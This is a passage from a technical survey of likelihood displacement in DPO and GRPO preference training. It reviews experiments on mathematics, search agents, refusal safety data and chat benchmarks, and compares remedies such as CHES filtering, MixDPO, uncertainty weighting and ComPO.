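| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen responses | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
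| The same fine-tuning, then DPO | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term, one round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |

On GSM8K, the chosen responses lost probability under ordinary DPO, yet the model's accuracy rose by 6.2 points. On MATH, the chosen responses gained a little probability, but accuracy did not improve. In these results, the change in the chosen responses' log-probability was therefore not a reliable guide to the change in accuracy.

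DPO did the clearest harm when it followed fine-tuning on the chosen responses, cutting accuracy from 65.2% to 60.3% on GSM8K and from 16.8% to 10.5% on MATH. The chosen responses' log-probability on GSM8K also fell most clearly in this setting, which is consistent with displacement being a cause. Adding the SFT term prevented this fall and gave much better accuracy, but in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024), the same kind of term made a multi-turn version of DPO perform worse.

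Pang and colleagues did not measure how similar the paired solutions were, but one of their plots shows that when they fine-tuned the model only on correct GSM8K solutions, the incorrect ones gained almost as much probability. Training on the chosen response alone changes the rejected response's log-probability by about k(c·r), so the result suggests that the gradient inner product was positive on average. Some of the shared gain may have come from learning the format rather than the reasoning, since every solution had to end with a line in the same "Final answer" format.

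Pal and colleagues measured similarity using edit distance. Other papers explain the problem without referring to similarity. *Preference Trees* reports that the chosen responses' implicit rewards fell below zero under DPO but kept rising under KTO and NCA, two other preference-training methods. The method with the highest final reward for chosen responses also performed best, while DPO had the lowest reward and the worst performance. With only three methods, this ordering is weak evidence that higher rewards caused better performance. However, the fact that rewards fell under DPO and rose under the other two methods suggests that the loss matters as well as the data.

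*Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent reasoning training, where chosen rewards stopped growing late in DPO while rejected rewards dropped sharply. Both papers attribute this pattern to DPO rewarding only the difference between the two responses. *ChainPrune* (2026) comes closer to the similarity hypothesis. It uses Yuan and colleagues' theory of gradient entanglement to explain why reasoning got worse when DPO trained models to prefer shortened solutions.

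DPO can also improve mathematical performance. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on solutions from a smaller model, testing all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions as the chosen and rejected responses. Every combination improved the model's mathematical performance, even choosing incorrect solutions over correct ones. Choosing correct solutions over incorrect ones improved it most. The early failures therefore do not show how DPO will affect other models trained on other pairs.

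### Lazy likelihood displacement

The most direct evidence linking partly correct solutions to lost probability comes from GRPO, which trains on groups of sampled answers. In its simplest version, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0, so training raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers the probability of every token in the incorrect ones.

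If a fraction p of the answers is correct, each correct answer has a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each incorrect answer has a weight of √(p/(1 − p)). For example, with seven correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has a weight of 0.38 and the incorrect one has a weight of 2.65. The correct and incorrect answers always have equal total weight, so an incorrect answer to a question the model usually gets right receives an especially large penalty.

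Deng and colleagues found that this training often barely raised the probability of correct answers, or even lowered it. They named this lazy likelihood displacement and defined it as a correct answer's log-probability ending below its starting value plus ε, where ε is a small number that may be zero. This is broader than likelihood displacement in DPO because a small gain can also count.

The researchers tested Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH problems, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on problems from AIME, a harder competition. Each model wrote eight answers per question, and they kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they made one GRPO update on that question alone, measured the average change in the log-probability of its correct answers, and then reset the model. Because of the reset, interference between questions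 cannot explain the results, though it might in a normal DPO run.

Correct answers lost probability on a substantial share of questions for the DeepSeek model, while many questions showed only small changes for the two Qwen models. When the researchers repeated each update without penalizing incorrect answers, the correct answers usually gained much more probability, and many of the worst-affected questions improved several times as much.

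If the update follows the gradient, removing the penalties removes only the terms that contain inner products between the gradients of correct and incorrect answers. A larger gain without penalties therefore means that these inner products were positive overall. On some questions, Qwen-2.5-Math gained less without the penalties, which suggests that the inner products were negative and that penalizing an incorrect answer can raise the probability of a correct one.

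Penalizing incorrect answers also helped the model solve problems. Across five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-Math averaged 41.14% after ordinary GRPO and 39.84% after training only on correct answers, up from 19.10% before training.

### What the worst-affected questions had in common

Deng and colleagues read the incorrect answers to the questions with the smallest gains and found that they were often nearly correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format.

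- One problem asked for the greatest integer n for which n² − 11n + 24 ≤ 0. The smallest Qwen model correctly found 8 but did not put it in the required box.
- Another problem asked how often the graph of a quadratic function meets two of its reflections. Qwen-2.5-Math counted the intersections with the first reflection correctly but missed the single intersection with the second, so it answered 20 instead of 21.
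- The DeepSeek model worked out several times that a redesigned lock would allow 770 more combinations. It kept rechecking its work until it hit the length limit, and so never gave a final answer.

These examples fit the similarity hypothesis, but the researchers did not report how often questions with larger gains had nearly correct wrong answers. Such answers may be common across all the questions. The lock problem is ambiguous because its incorrect answer was very long as well as mostly right, and a long answer has more tokens that can affect the correct answers.

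Estimates for individual tokens give further support. One problem asked how many primes below 30 are odd. An incorrect answer listed all the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it left out 29 and counted eight odd primes instead of nine. Deng and colleagues estimated how much the penalty on each token held back the correct answers. The tokens with the highest estimates included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to the correct part of the reasoning. In the quadratic problem, the words of the faulty step had low estimates. The researchers used these estimates to reduce the penalty on the most harmful tokens.

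### A hidden-embedding score for groups

To predict which questions would gain least, Deng and colleagues used their group version of Razin and colleagues' theorem. For two answers y and z, let s(y, z) be the sum, over every position in y and every position in z, of the inner product of the hidden embeddings times the inner product of the prediction errors. For a correct answer y in a group of G answers, their group weighted hidden embedding score can then be written as

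group score = G √(p(1 − p)) × [ average s(y, incorrect) − average s(y, correct) ]

where the second average includes y itself. A higher score predicts a smaller gain or a larger fall. This form follows from the equal total weights on the two sides, and it shows that the score is positive only when y is more similar, in this sense, to the incorrect answers than to the correct ones.

Suppose a group has eight answers, s(y, y) is 10, and s is 4 between y and every other correct answer. The table shows how the score depends on the number of correct answers and on their similarity to the incorrect ones.

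| Correct answers | Average s with incorrect answers | Average s with correct answers | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 | −10.4 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7 | −5.2 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 5 | +1.7 |

In this example, similar incorrect answers lower the likelihood of y only when most of the group is correct. In that case, y's similarity to itself makes up a smaller part of the average that protects y's likelihood from falling.

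The group score keeps the coefficients that the CHES score omits, so s(y, z) is exactly the inner product of the two answers' gradients with respect to the token unembeddings. If training changed only the unembeddings, the score would give the entire effect of a small step. In a full model, training also changes the hidden embeddings, and the score leaves out the effect of those changes.

The researchers tested the score on 57 AIME questions with the DeepSeek model and 47 MATH questions with Qwen-2.5-Math. They ranked the questions by group score and, separately, by how little one update raised the likelihood of the correct answers. They then counted how many questions appeared in the top ten of both rankings.

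| Model | Overlap in the top ten | Expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 50% | 17.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math, 1.5B | 60% | 21.3% |

A random ranking would do at least this well about once in 100 tries for the first model and once in 350 for the second, so the score clearly carries some information. But a random ranking is easy to beat, and the score missed half of the worst-affected questions for one model and four in ten for the other. As with the CHES score, answer length could explain some of the result.

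The theorem also assumes that all the answers to a question begin with different tokens, which Deng and colleagues call a mild assumption. The assumption fails in their example about primes, where the correct and incorrect answers both begin "To determine". Allowing for a shared opening is harder with a group of eight answers than with a pair, because the answers can diverge at different points.

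### Rarity and sampling

Correct answers can also gain little probability for reasons other than similarity. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compares the probabilities of sampled answers to 800 problems before and after GRPO. Training often raised the probability of the correct answers that were already the most likely in their group, but almost never the probability of the least likely ones. A model might therefore improve slowly on a question whose correct answers are all rare, even if the incorrect answers look nothing like them. However, rarity cannot easily explain the gap Deng and colleagues found between training with and without penalties, because both versions used the same correct answers.

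*ANCORA* (2026) attributes the drop in correct answers' probability to the small number of incorrect answers in each group. Ideally, training would spread its penalty over every possible incorrect answer, but GRPO concentrates it on the few that the model wrote, so the model learns to avoid those specific answers. This account still relies on a form of similarity, because the correct answers that lose probability are the ones that share "parameter-space structure" with the penalized answers.

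### Search agents

The same problem can be more severe when a model answers a question in several steps using tools. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (December 2025) examines models that reason, send a query to a search engine, read the results, and either search again or answer. GRPO gives one reward for the whole sequence, so a good search followed by a wrong answer gets the same penalty as a bad search.

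Early in training, the likelihood of correct responses stayed almost flat while the reward rose. From about step 60 to step 120, the likelihood fell steadily while the reward kept rising. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients became extremely large and training collapsed. In a test like that of Deng and colleagues, with one update per question, correct responses became less likely on more than half of the questions by steps 120 to 140.

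The study links part of this decline to similarity between correct and incorrect responses. The first search in an incorrect response counted as correct if it retrieved the same documents as a correct response. The share of incorrect responses with a correct first search rose to about 60% by step 140. Over the same period, the likelihood of the first action fell faster than that of the second.

Shared searches alone would not reverse the gain, though. Suppose all the correct responses in a group and 60% of the incorrect ones began with the same query. Because the correct and incorrect responses carry equal total weight, the net effect would still push the query's likelihood up, at 40% of full strength. The gain would be lazy, but the likelihood would fall only with another effect, such as penalties on other tokens that resemble the query.

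The study closely examines the two questions that lost the most likelihood at step 140 and attributes the losses to different causes.

In one pair, the question asked who won the 2015 National Rugby League grand final. The correct response answered "North Queensland Cowboys", and the incorrect one answered "North Queensland". The researchers describe the final answer as the only difference, and they blame the similarity of the responses for the loss. However, the printed responses also differ in their search queries ("NRL grand final 2015 winner" and "who won nrl grand final 2015") and in the wording of their opening thoughts. Their plans and most of what they retrieved are similar, but the responses are not nearly identical by edit distance.

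One question asked for the main character in *Green Eggs and Ham*. The correct response made one search and answered "Sam-I-Am". The incorrect response began with a long stretch of nonsense, broke the rules for using the search tool, and then answered "The first-person narrator". The researchers attribute the likelihood displacement to the length and low likelihood of the incorrect response. Its many unlikely tokens can have a large combined effect even if no part of it closely resembles the correct response.

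Two examples cannot show how much each cause contributes across the data. The causes can also occur together. For example, the opening thoughts in the rugby responses contain some garbled phrases to which the model may have assigned low probability. After step 80, incorrect responses were consistently less likely than correct ones, so low likelihood was probably also a factor in many cases that involved similarity.

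The learning method also affects stability. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a second model to estimate the value of each step, was more stable than GRPO on comparable tasks. This suggests that partly correct responses alone are not enough to cause a collapse, since PPO should then have been just as vulnerable.

### What carries over to DPO

A GRPO group with one correct and one incorrect answer gives both a weight of 1. Leaving aside GRPO's safeguards against large changes, its update then points in the same direction as a DPO step on that pair. The same basic mechanism therefore applies to GRPO. Penalizing a wrong solution also penalizes its correct steps, which lowers the probability of the right solution to the extent that the two solutions' gradients align.

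The effect may differ in size between GRPO and DPO. In a larger GRPO group, a correct answer can gain from the other correct answers, while a DPO pair contains only one. GRPO also samples new answers from the current model as it trains, so once a wrong answer becomes unlikely, it rarely appears again and the penalties apply to other answers. Ordinary DPO penalizes the same rejected response on every pass through the data. This penalty weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so a one-update GRPO experiment cannot show how far a chosen response's likelihood will fall over a long DPO run.

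The top-ten test does not validate the CHES score for mathematics either, because it used a different score and ranked questions instead of pairs. A direct test would train a model with DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, then compare each pair's CHES score with the change in the likelihood of its chosen response.

Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on correct solutions alone beat ordinary DPO on both mathematics datasets, whereas Deng and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone did worse than ordinary GRPO. The models and data also differed, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that penalizing incorrect solutions will help in DPO because it helps in GRPO. Incorrect solutions were still useful to Pang and colleagues once the SFT term kept the correct ones from losing probability, and DPO with the SFT term gave the best accuracy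 on all three datasets.

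## Removing similar pairs from the training data

If similar pairs make chosen responses lose probability, the most direct remedy is to leave those pairs out. Razin and colleagues tried this with the length-normalized CHES score. Their filter stopped DPO from making two models less safe, but the chosen responses still lost probability. In a later trial on chat data, CHES filtering produced weaker models than ordinary DPO.

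### The filtering procedure

The filter runs once, before DPO begins:

1. Take the model from which DPO will start, after any supervised fine-tuning.
2. Run it over the dataset to compute each pair's length-normalized CHES score.
3. Rank the pairs and keep the share with the lowest scores.
4. Train on those pairs with the usual DPO loss.

Normalizing for length tends to move near-identical pairs from the middle of the ranking to near the top, so the filter should remove them early. In a mathematics dataset, a correct solution paired with a copy containing one wrong digit would be among the first pairs removed.

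The theory provides no cutoff, so a developer has to choose what share of pairs to keep, train on them, and check the result. A fixed share also ignores how risky the dataset is as a whole. Keeping half the pairs discards the other half whether the dataset is full of sharply contrasting responses or near-copies.

Rescoring the pairs during training would keep the ranking up to date as the hidden embeddings change. But each rescoring would require another forward pass over the data, including the discarded pairs if they might be restored. The published tests of the filter ranked the pairs only once, so whether rescoring helps is unknown.

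### The refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the filter on the safety training in which DPO had made models refuse less often. They started with 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests that a model should decline. They dropped 15 that lacked a human-labeled refusal or non-refusal and used 85% of the rest, about 370 prompts, for training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. A refusal was always chosen over a non-refusal. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model picked the chosen one.

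Most of the resulting pairs contained two refusals. Training on all the pairs with DPO caused the large drop in refusal rates described earlier, and the drop was similar on held-out test prompts.

When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, the drop disappeared. Adding an SFT term to the loss and training on all the pairs also prevented it. Filtering raised refusal rates more, even though the researchers had tried three weights for the SFT term and used the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares.

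The filter also made training much shorter. Keeping 5% of the 370 pairs left about 18. Each update used up to 32 pairs and training made one pass through the data, so the filtered run had about one update, compared with 12 for the full dataset. The 15% limit left about 55 pairs, enough for two updates. The larger shares that failed included pairs with more similar responses, but they also meant more updates.

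The number of updates could matter a great deal, because the one-step theory has trouble explaining the original drop. The researchers got similar results when they ignored the reward model and picked the chosen response at random from two of the same type. Reversing the labels of a pair reverses its first small training step. Averaged over the two possible labelings, the pair's own effect on the chosen response's log-probability is

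½ k ( ‖c‖² − c·r ) + ½ k ( ‖r‖² − c·r ) = ½ k ‖c − r‖²

which is never negative. The effects of other randomly labeled pairs average out to zero. Most of the damage in the randomly labeled runs therefore probably came from later steps, or from steps too large for the formula to describe. A run that stops after one update avoids the later steps whichever pairs it uses.

Razin and colleagues do not report a run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would show how much of the benefit came from stopping early. Stopping early could leave the refusal rate near its starting value, but the filtered runs raised it, so the choice of pairs probably helped too.

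### The chosen responses still lost probability

An appendix to the paper gives the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over three runs. The refusal results in the last column apply to both models.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO on all pairs with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
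| DPO on the lowest-scoring 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Higher than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labeled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The filter reduced the loss of probability but was far from eliminating it. For Llama, even the reduction is uncertain because the unfiltered result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 22.1). The pattern was the same under IPO, where the filtered runs ended at −45.9 for Gemma and −29.2 for Llama.

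In the slides for a talk, Razin and colleagues describe filtering as going "beyond adding an SFT term to the loss". That is true of refusal rates, but the SFT term did far better on the chosen responses' log-probability. This is expected, because the term adds a multiple of ‖c‖² to the change in that log-probability at every step.

The paper doesn't make clear which pairs the filtered averages cover, and their meaning depends on this. It describes them only as averages "over the training sets", which could mean the 18 or so pairs that the filter kept or all 370.

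If the probability changes were measured on the kept pairs, they are hard to explain with the CHES score. These pairs had the lowest CHES scores in the dataset, yet their chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability. In the percentile test on UltraFeedback, by contrast, the chosen responses in the lowest-scoring pairs gained probability. An out-of-date ranking cannot explain the loss, because the scores came from the starting model and there was only about one update.

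The size of the first update might matter, because the theory describes very small steps and may not apply to a large one. The RMSProp optimizer rescales gradients using a running average of their recent size. Under the default settings in PyTorch, the software library the researchers used, that average starts at zero, so the first step moves each parameter by about ten times the learning rate unless the learning rate starts lower.

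If the averages cover all 370 pairs, the fall is less troubling. Most of those pairs were left out of the filtered run, and their chosen responses were mainly refusals in the starting model's wording. A model that has learned to refuse in different words would give those refusals less probability. This displacement would be benign and consistent with the higher refusal rates.

The full set also includes pairs in which neither response is a refusal. In these pairs, the chosen response complies with an unsafe request and ought to become less likely. Such responses can be long. If a fifth of the pairs were of this kind and their chosen responses each lost 140 units, the average would fall by 28, about as much as it did for Llama, even if no refusal became less likely.

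The paper's treatment of the human-labeled pairs supports the first reading. It cites the rise in that row as evidence that those pairs did not cause displacement, and it defines displacement in terms of the pairs used in training. If the filtered row follows the same rule, it covers the kept pairs. Reporting the filtered results separately for kept and discarded pairs, and for refusals and non-refusals, would show which reading is correct.

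The change in the chosen responses' log-probability was a poor indicator of safety. Training on the filtered data lowered it and training with the SFT term raised it, yet the models trained on the filtered data refused more often.

### Would a label check do as well?

The filter may have worked by selecting pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. DPO penalizes a harmful answer in these pairs, but it penalizes a refusal when both responses are refusals.

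Razin and colleagues plotted the ranking for Llama and found that mixed pairs tended to score lower than pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals. The lowest 5% may therefore have been mostly mixed pairs. The researchers could have selected the mixed pairs without computing hidden embeddings, because the judge model had already labeled every response.

Two of their other results suggest that a label check would work. First, training on the human-labeled dataset, in which every pair had one refusal and one non-refusal, caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. However, that dataset's responses also came from a variety of models, and the learning rate was a fifth of that in the filtered runs. Second, training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset did. The researchers do not report a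 run on the mixed pairs alone, which would test the label check directly.

The drop is less surprising when both responses in a pair are non-refusals, because those pairs contain no refusal to reinforce. Training a model to prefer one compliant answer over another could make it more compliant even without likelihood displacement.

The published percentages give an upper limit on the number of mixed pairs. The refusal rate equals the share of pairs with two refusals plus half the share of mixed pairs. Llama's refusal rate was 74.4%, and at least 70% of its pairs contained two refusals, so no more than about 9% of its pairs, or 33, could have been mixed. For Gemma, the limit is 21%, or 78 pairs. These figures are approximate because the researchers sampled the training responses with more randomness than they used to measure refusal rates.

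If the limit for Llama is about right, the lowest-scoring 5% of pairs could all have been mixed, but at least 22 of the 55 pairs in the lowest-scoring 15% must have contained two responses of the same type. Training on that 15% still did not lower the refusal rate. Either same-type pairs with low CHES scores do little harm, or the mixed pairs were enough to outweigh them. Only the first explanation would make the CHES score more useful than a label check.

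A label check works only when a simple label separates good responses from bad ones. In a mathematics dataset, each pair usually contains one correct and one incorrect answer, so the label cannot be used to find pairs that are too similar. General chat data has no such label. A score based on hidden embeddings would be most valuable in these settings, but the refusal experiment does not cover them.

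### Filtering general chat data

Razin and colleagues left open whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following. Pang, Zhu and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (February 2026), as a baseline for their own method, MixDPO, which uses supervised fine-tuning on pairs whose responses have similar ratings. They started from a Llama-3-8B model already trained to chat and used CHES scores to keep either 90% or 50% of roughly 60,000 pairs. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval 2 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

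| Training | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, by CHES | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on 50% of pairs, by CHES | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| DPO on all pairs with an SFT term | 4.25% | 8.45% |

Both filtered models did worse than ordinary DPO. The model trained on 90% of the data trailed it by 2.9 points and the model trained on 50% by 4.8 points. The standard error of ordinary DPO's raw win rate is 1.3 points, so chance could explain the smaller gap but is less likely to explain the larger one.

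Filtering still beat the SFT term on both measures, as it had on refusals. It also beat DPOP and Cal-DPO, two modified losses meant to protect the chosen response, whose length-adjusted win rates were 4.53% and 4.56%. Every remedy for displacement in this comparison except MixDPO therefore produced a worse model than ordinary DPO. One possible explanation is that displacement does little harm in general chat, as Razin and colleagues had suggested, so the remedies' side effects outweigh any benefit.

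The comparison has several gaps, though:

- Pang, Zhu and colleagues do not report the chosen responses' log-probabilities for the filtered runs. The filter may have reduced displacement without improving the answers, or it may not have reduced displacement at all.
- They do not say whether they normalized the scores for length. Without that step, the filter would favor pairs with a long chosen response and a short rejected one, which could teach the model to write longer answers.
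- There is no run on a random half of the data. The lower win rates could come from having fewer pairs, whichever ones the filter removed.
- The ordinary DPO model was one that another research group had released, so its training may have differed in other ways.

The shares of pairs kept were also far larger than those that worked in the refusal experiment. Keeping 5% of UltraFeedback would leave about 3,000 pairs, compared with 18 in the refusal experiment, but nobody appears to have published that test.

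Discarding pairs by a criterion other than similarity can help. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* introduced Selective DPO, which removes pairs that are too difficult for the model, and reported AlpacaEval 2 win rates 9–16% better than those of ordinary DPO. Pang, Zhu and colleagues did not find a consistent benefit in their experiments. On the same Llama-3-8B model, Selective DPO raised the raw win rate from 16.77% to 30.43% but lowered the length-adjusted rate from 9.37% to 8.85%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted rate fell from 19.53% to 3.25%. These results show how much a filter's effect can depend on the model and the metric, though they do not bear directly on similarity.

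### What the filter costs

Filtering does little harm if the discarded pairs contain little useful training signal. That may have been the case in the refusal experiment, where the filter discarded about 350 of the 370 pairs. Most of them ranked one refusal above another, and a model can learn little about when to refuse from such a comparison. In chat data, two similar responses may differ in accuracy or tone, so filtering them out to reduce the risk of likelihood displacement also removes useful training signal.

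Deng and colleagues object to this loss of data. They also point out that discarding pairs does not help correct responses whose probability rises too little. GRPO, which they study, has no fixed dataset to filter in advance.

Filtering pairs by CHES score can take more computing time than it saves. Pang, Zhu and colleagues needed 50 minutes on eight H100 processors to compute the scores for UltraFeedback, while training on the whole dataset took about 40. Scoring the pairs and then training on half of them would therefore have taken about 70 minutes. Even keeping only 5% would have taken longer than training on the whole dataset without scoring.

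Scoring should not be that slow, since a forward pass needs only about a third of the computation of a training step. The same group also ran forward passes to compute the DPO losses that Selective DPO uses for ranking, and this took 20 minutes. A better implementation could probably bring scoring closer to that time. But the scores depend on the model, so a developer would have to recompute them for each new one.

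The CHES score could also help create pairs instead of removing them. Razin and colleagues suggest generating a pool of candidate responses for each prompt, possibly from several models, and using the score to choose two that are sufficiently distinct. If one model refused a prompt twice, the prompt could then stay in the dataset if another model gave a sufficiently different response. This would require more generation and labeling, and they left it for future work.

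## Giving similar pairs or shared tokens less weight

Filtering loses whatever the model could have learned from the discarded pairs. Several research groups have tried keeping the pairs and changing how strongly they affect the model. An ordinary DPO step moves the parameters by k(c − r), where c and r are the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. A remedy can change the pair's overall weight k, give c and r different weights, or remove some tokens' contributions from the gradients.

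### The effect on one near-identical pair

This example uses the train sentences again, with "noon" in the chosen response and "midnight" in the rejected one, but the shared ending is now 30 tokens long. As before, "noon" has a probability of 0.4 and "midnight" 0.3, and each later token has a probability of 0.85 after "noon" and 0.70 after "midnight". Excluding the shared opening, ‖c‖² is 1.89, ‖r‖² is 6.14 and c·r is 2.34. The table shows how one step with k = 1 changes the log-probabilities under the simplified analysis by Yuan and colleagues, in which training adjusts the scores directly.

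| Step | Chosen response | Rejected response | "Noon" relative to "midnight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | −0.45 | −3.80 | +2.00 |
| DPO at half weight | −0.23 | −1.90 | +1.00 |
| Raise the chosen response and ignore the rejected one | +1.89 | +2.34 | +0.90 |
| Divide each gradient by its length | +0.43 | −0.78 | +1.10 |
| Train only on the differing word | +0.90 | −1.10 | +2.00 |
| Stop penalizing the shared ending of the rejected response | +2.25 | +1.60 | +2.00 |

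Giving a whole pair a different positive weight multiplies every change by the same number, so it can't turn the fall in probability into a rise. Halving the weight halves the fall, but it also halves what the model learns about the correct word. The signs of the changes matter more than their sizes, because a developer can also adjust the sizes through the learning rate.

The remaining steps all make the chosen response more likely. Two of them also make the rejected response more likely as a whole, because the responses share an ending that gains probability. The model still learns to prefer "noon", which is all it can learn from this pair.

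### Switching the loss for pairs with close ratings

MixDPO, which Pang, Zhu and colleagues proposed in February 2026, trains only on the chosen response when the two responses in a pair have similar ratings. The researchers used UltraFeedback, in which a language model has rated every response. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the two ratings and ran DPO from the widest gaps to the narrowest. For the 7,387 pairs with a gap below 0.5, they switched to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response.

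They compared the results with ordinary DPO's on three chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
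| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14% | 4.72% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67% | 6.71% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 but worse on Arena-Hard with Llama, although the paper describes its improvement as consistent across the three benchmarks.

The benefit depended heavily on which pairs got the fine-tuning loss. When the researchers raised the cutoff from 0.5 to 1, Llama's length-adjusted win rate dropped to 6.48%. At 1.5, which covered about half the data, it was 3.80%, almost exactly the model's starting rate. In another run, they applied the fine-tuning loss to the second-hardest tenth of the pairs and used DPO on the hardest tenth. The win rate fell to 8.72%, slightly below ordinary DPO.

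Pang, Zhu and colleagues present MixDPO as a way to avoid likelihood displacement, but they report benchmark scores and not the chosen responses' log-probabilities. Responses with close ratings also don't necessarily have similar text. When they measured the distance between paired responses with a separate embedding model, pairs with closer ratings tended to be further apart. They call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault. If the measurement is right, MixDPO mostly isn't selecting similar pairs, and its gains are little evidence about the effect of similarity.

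The researchers also tried MixDPO with embedding distance in place of the rating gap, which explicitly tests treating pairs differently according to their similarity. The length-adjusted win rate was 8.75%, below ordinary DPO's, and the raw win rate was 19.13%, somewhat above it. I would not read much into this result, because the run used a tenth of the main run's learning rate and the distances came from a different model than the one being trained.

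### Weighting pairs by uncertainty

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, aimed to make smaller updates on pairs with doubtful labels or similar responses. They trained five small reward models on different parts of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and measured each response's uncertainty, u, by how much the five models disagreed.

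Their addition scheme adds the chosen response's uncertainty minus the rejected one's to the difference in implicit rewards inside the DPO loss. At the start of training, every pair normally has a weight of 0.5. With this scheme, the weight drops to 0.27 if the chosen response's uncertainty is higher by 1 and rises to 0.73 if it is lower by 1. Equal uncertainties cancel, and the two responses in a near-identical pair would probably have similar uncertainties, so the scheme would hardly change the pair's weight.

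To prevent the cancellation, the multiplication scheme multiplies each response's implicit reward by e^(u/τ), where τ is a constant. This factor is never below 1 and both implicit rewards start at zero, so an uncertain pair gets a larger first update than it would under DPO. The paper, however, describes the effect as a weaker gradient for uncertain pairs. If the two uncertainties are equal, the scheme amounts to training that pair with a larger β. The update then shrinks sooner as the margin grows, and the pair has less influence than under DPO only at that later stage.

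The researchers tested the schemes on GPT-2 Medium and scored the models' answers with the reward models.

| Training | Mean reward, 500 prompts | Mean reward, 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Addition, medium strength | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Multiplication, medium strength | 0.099 | −0.083 |

The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.014, so the advantage of multiplication is unlikely to be chance. However, the reward models matched the human label on only 67% of test pairs, and they supplied both the uncertainties and the final scores. A model could therefore score well by learning the reward models' quirks. Houliston and colleagues measured rewards, not log-probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show whether either scheme reduced displacement.

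### Comparing perturbed models

ComPO, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, does not follow the DPO gradient on pairs whose responses have similar log-probabilities under the reference model. It makes small random changes to the model and checks which ones help. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, the extended version from 2026, gives the practical procedure:

1. Train on the other pairs with DPO or a similar method.
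2. Take a low-gap pair and add a small random vector to the weights of the output layer, which contains the token unembeddings. Keep all other weights fixed.
3. Count the change as a success if it makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.
4. Repeat this with 1,600 to 1,800 random vectors, then add up the successful vectors and subtract the others.
5. Scale the result to length 1 and set its small entries to zero, which leaves about 1% of them.
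6. If more than 20% of the vectors succeeded, move the weights in the resulting direction, by an amount proportional to the success rate. Otherwise, leave the model unchanged.

Freezing everything below the output layer keeps the hidden embeddings fixed, so they can't change in the way that lowered the probability of "No" when Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer it over "Never".

ComPO's 20% rule can filter out the most entangled pairs, even though the method is meant to help with difficult ones. A very small random change succeeds if it has a positive inner product with c and a negative one with r. If the angle between c and r is θ degrees, the chance of this is θ/360. Perpendicular gradients give a success rate of 25%, and a rate above 20% requires an angle above 72 degrees, or a cosine below about 0.31. The gradients in the train example have a cosine of 0.69 and an angle of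 47 degrees, so only 13% of changes would succeed. If the output-layer gradients had the same angle, ComPO would skip the pair.

The 2026 paper reports the number of successes for each of ten low-gap pairs, averaged over eight runs, and these averages range from 242 to 591. If the runs used the usual 1,600 vectors for that model, three of the ten pairs fell below the 20% cutoff.

The main experiments used only 100 low-gap pairs per model. The table compares ordinary DPO on all pairs with DPO on the high-gap pairs followed by ComPO.

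| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted: DPO | With ComPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | With ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.71% | 11.66% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.14% | 26.17% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
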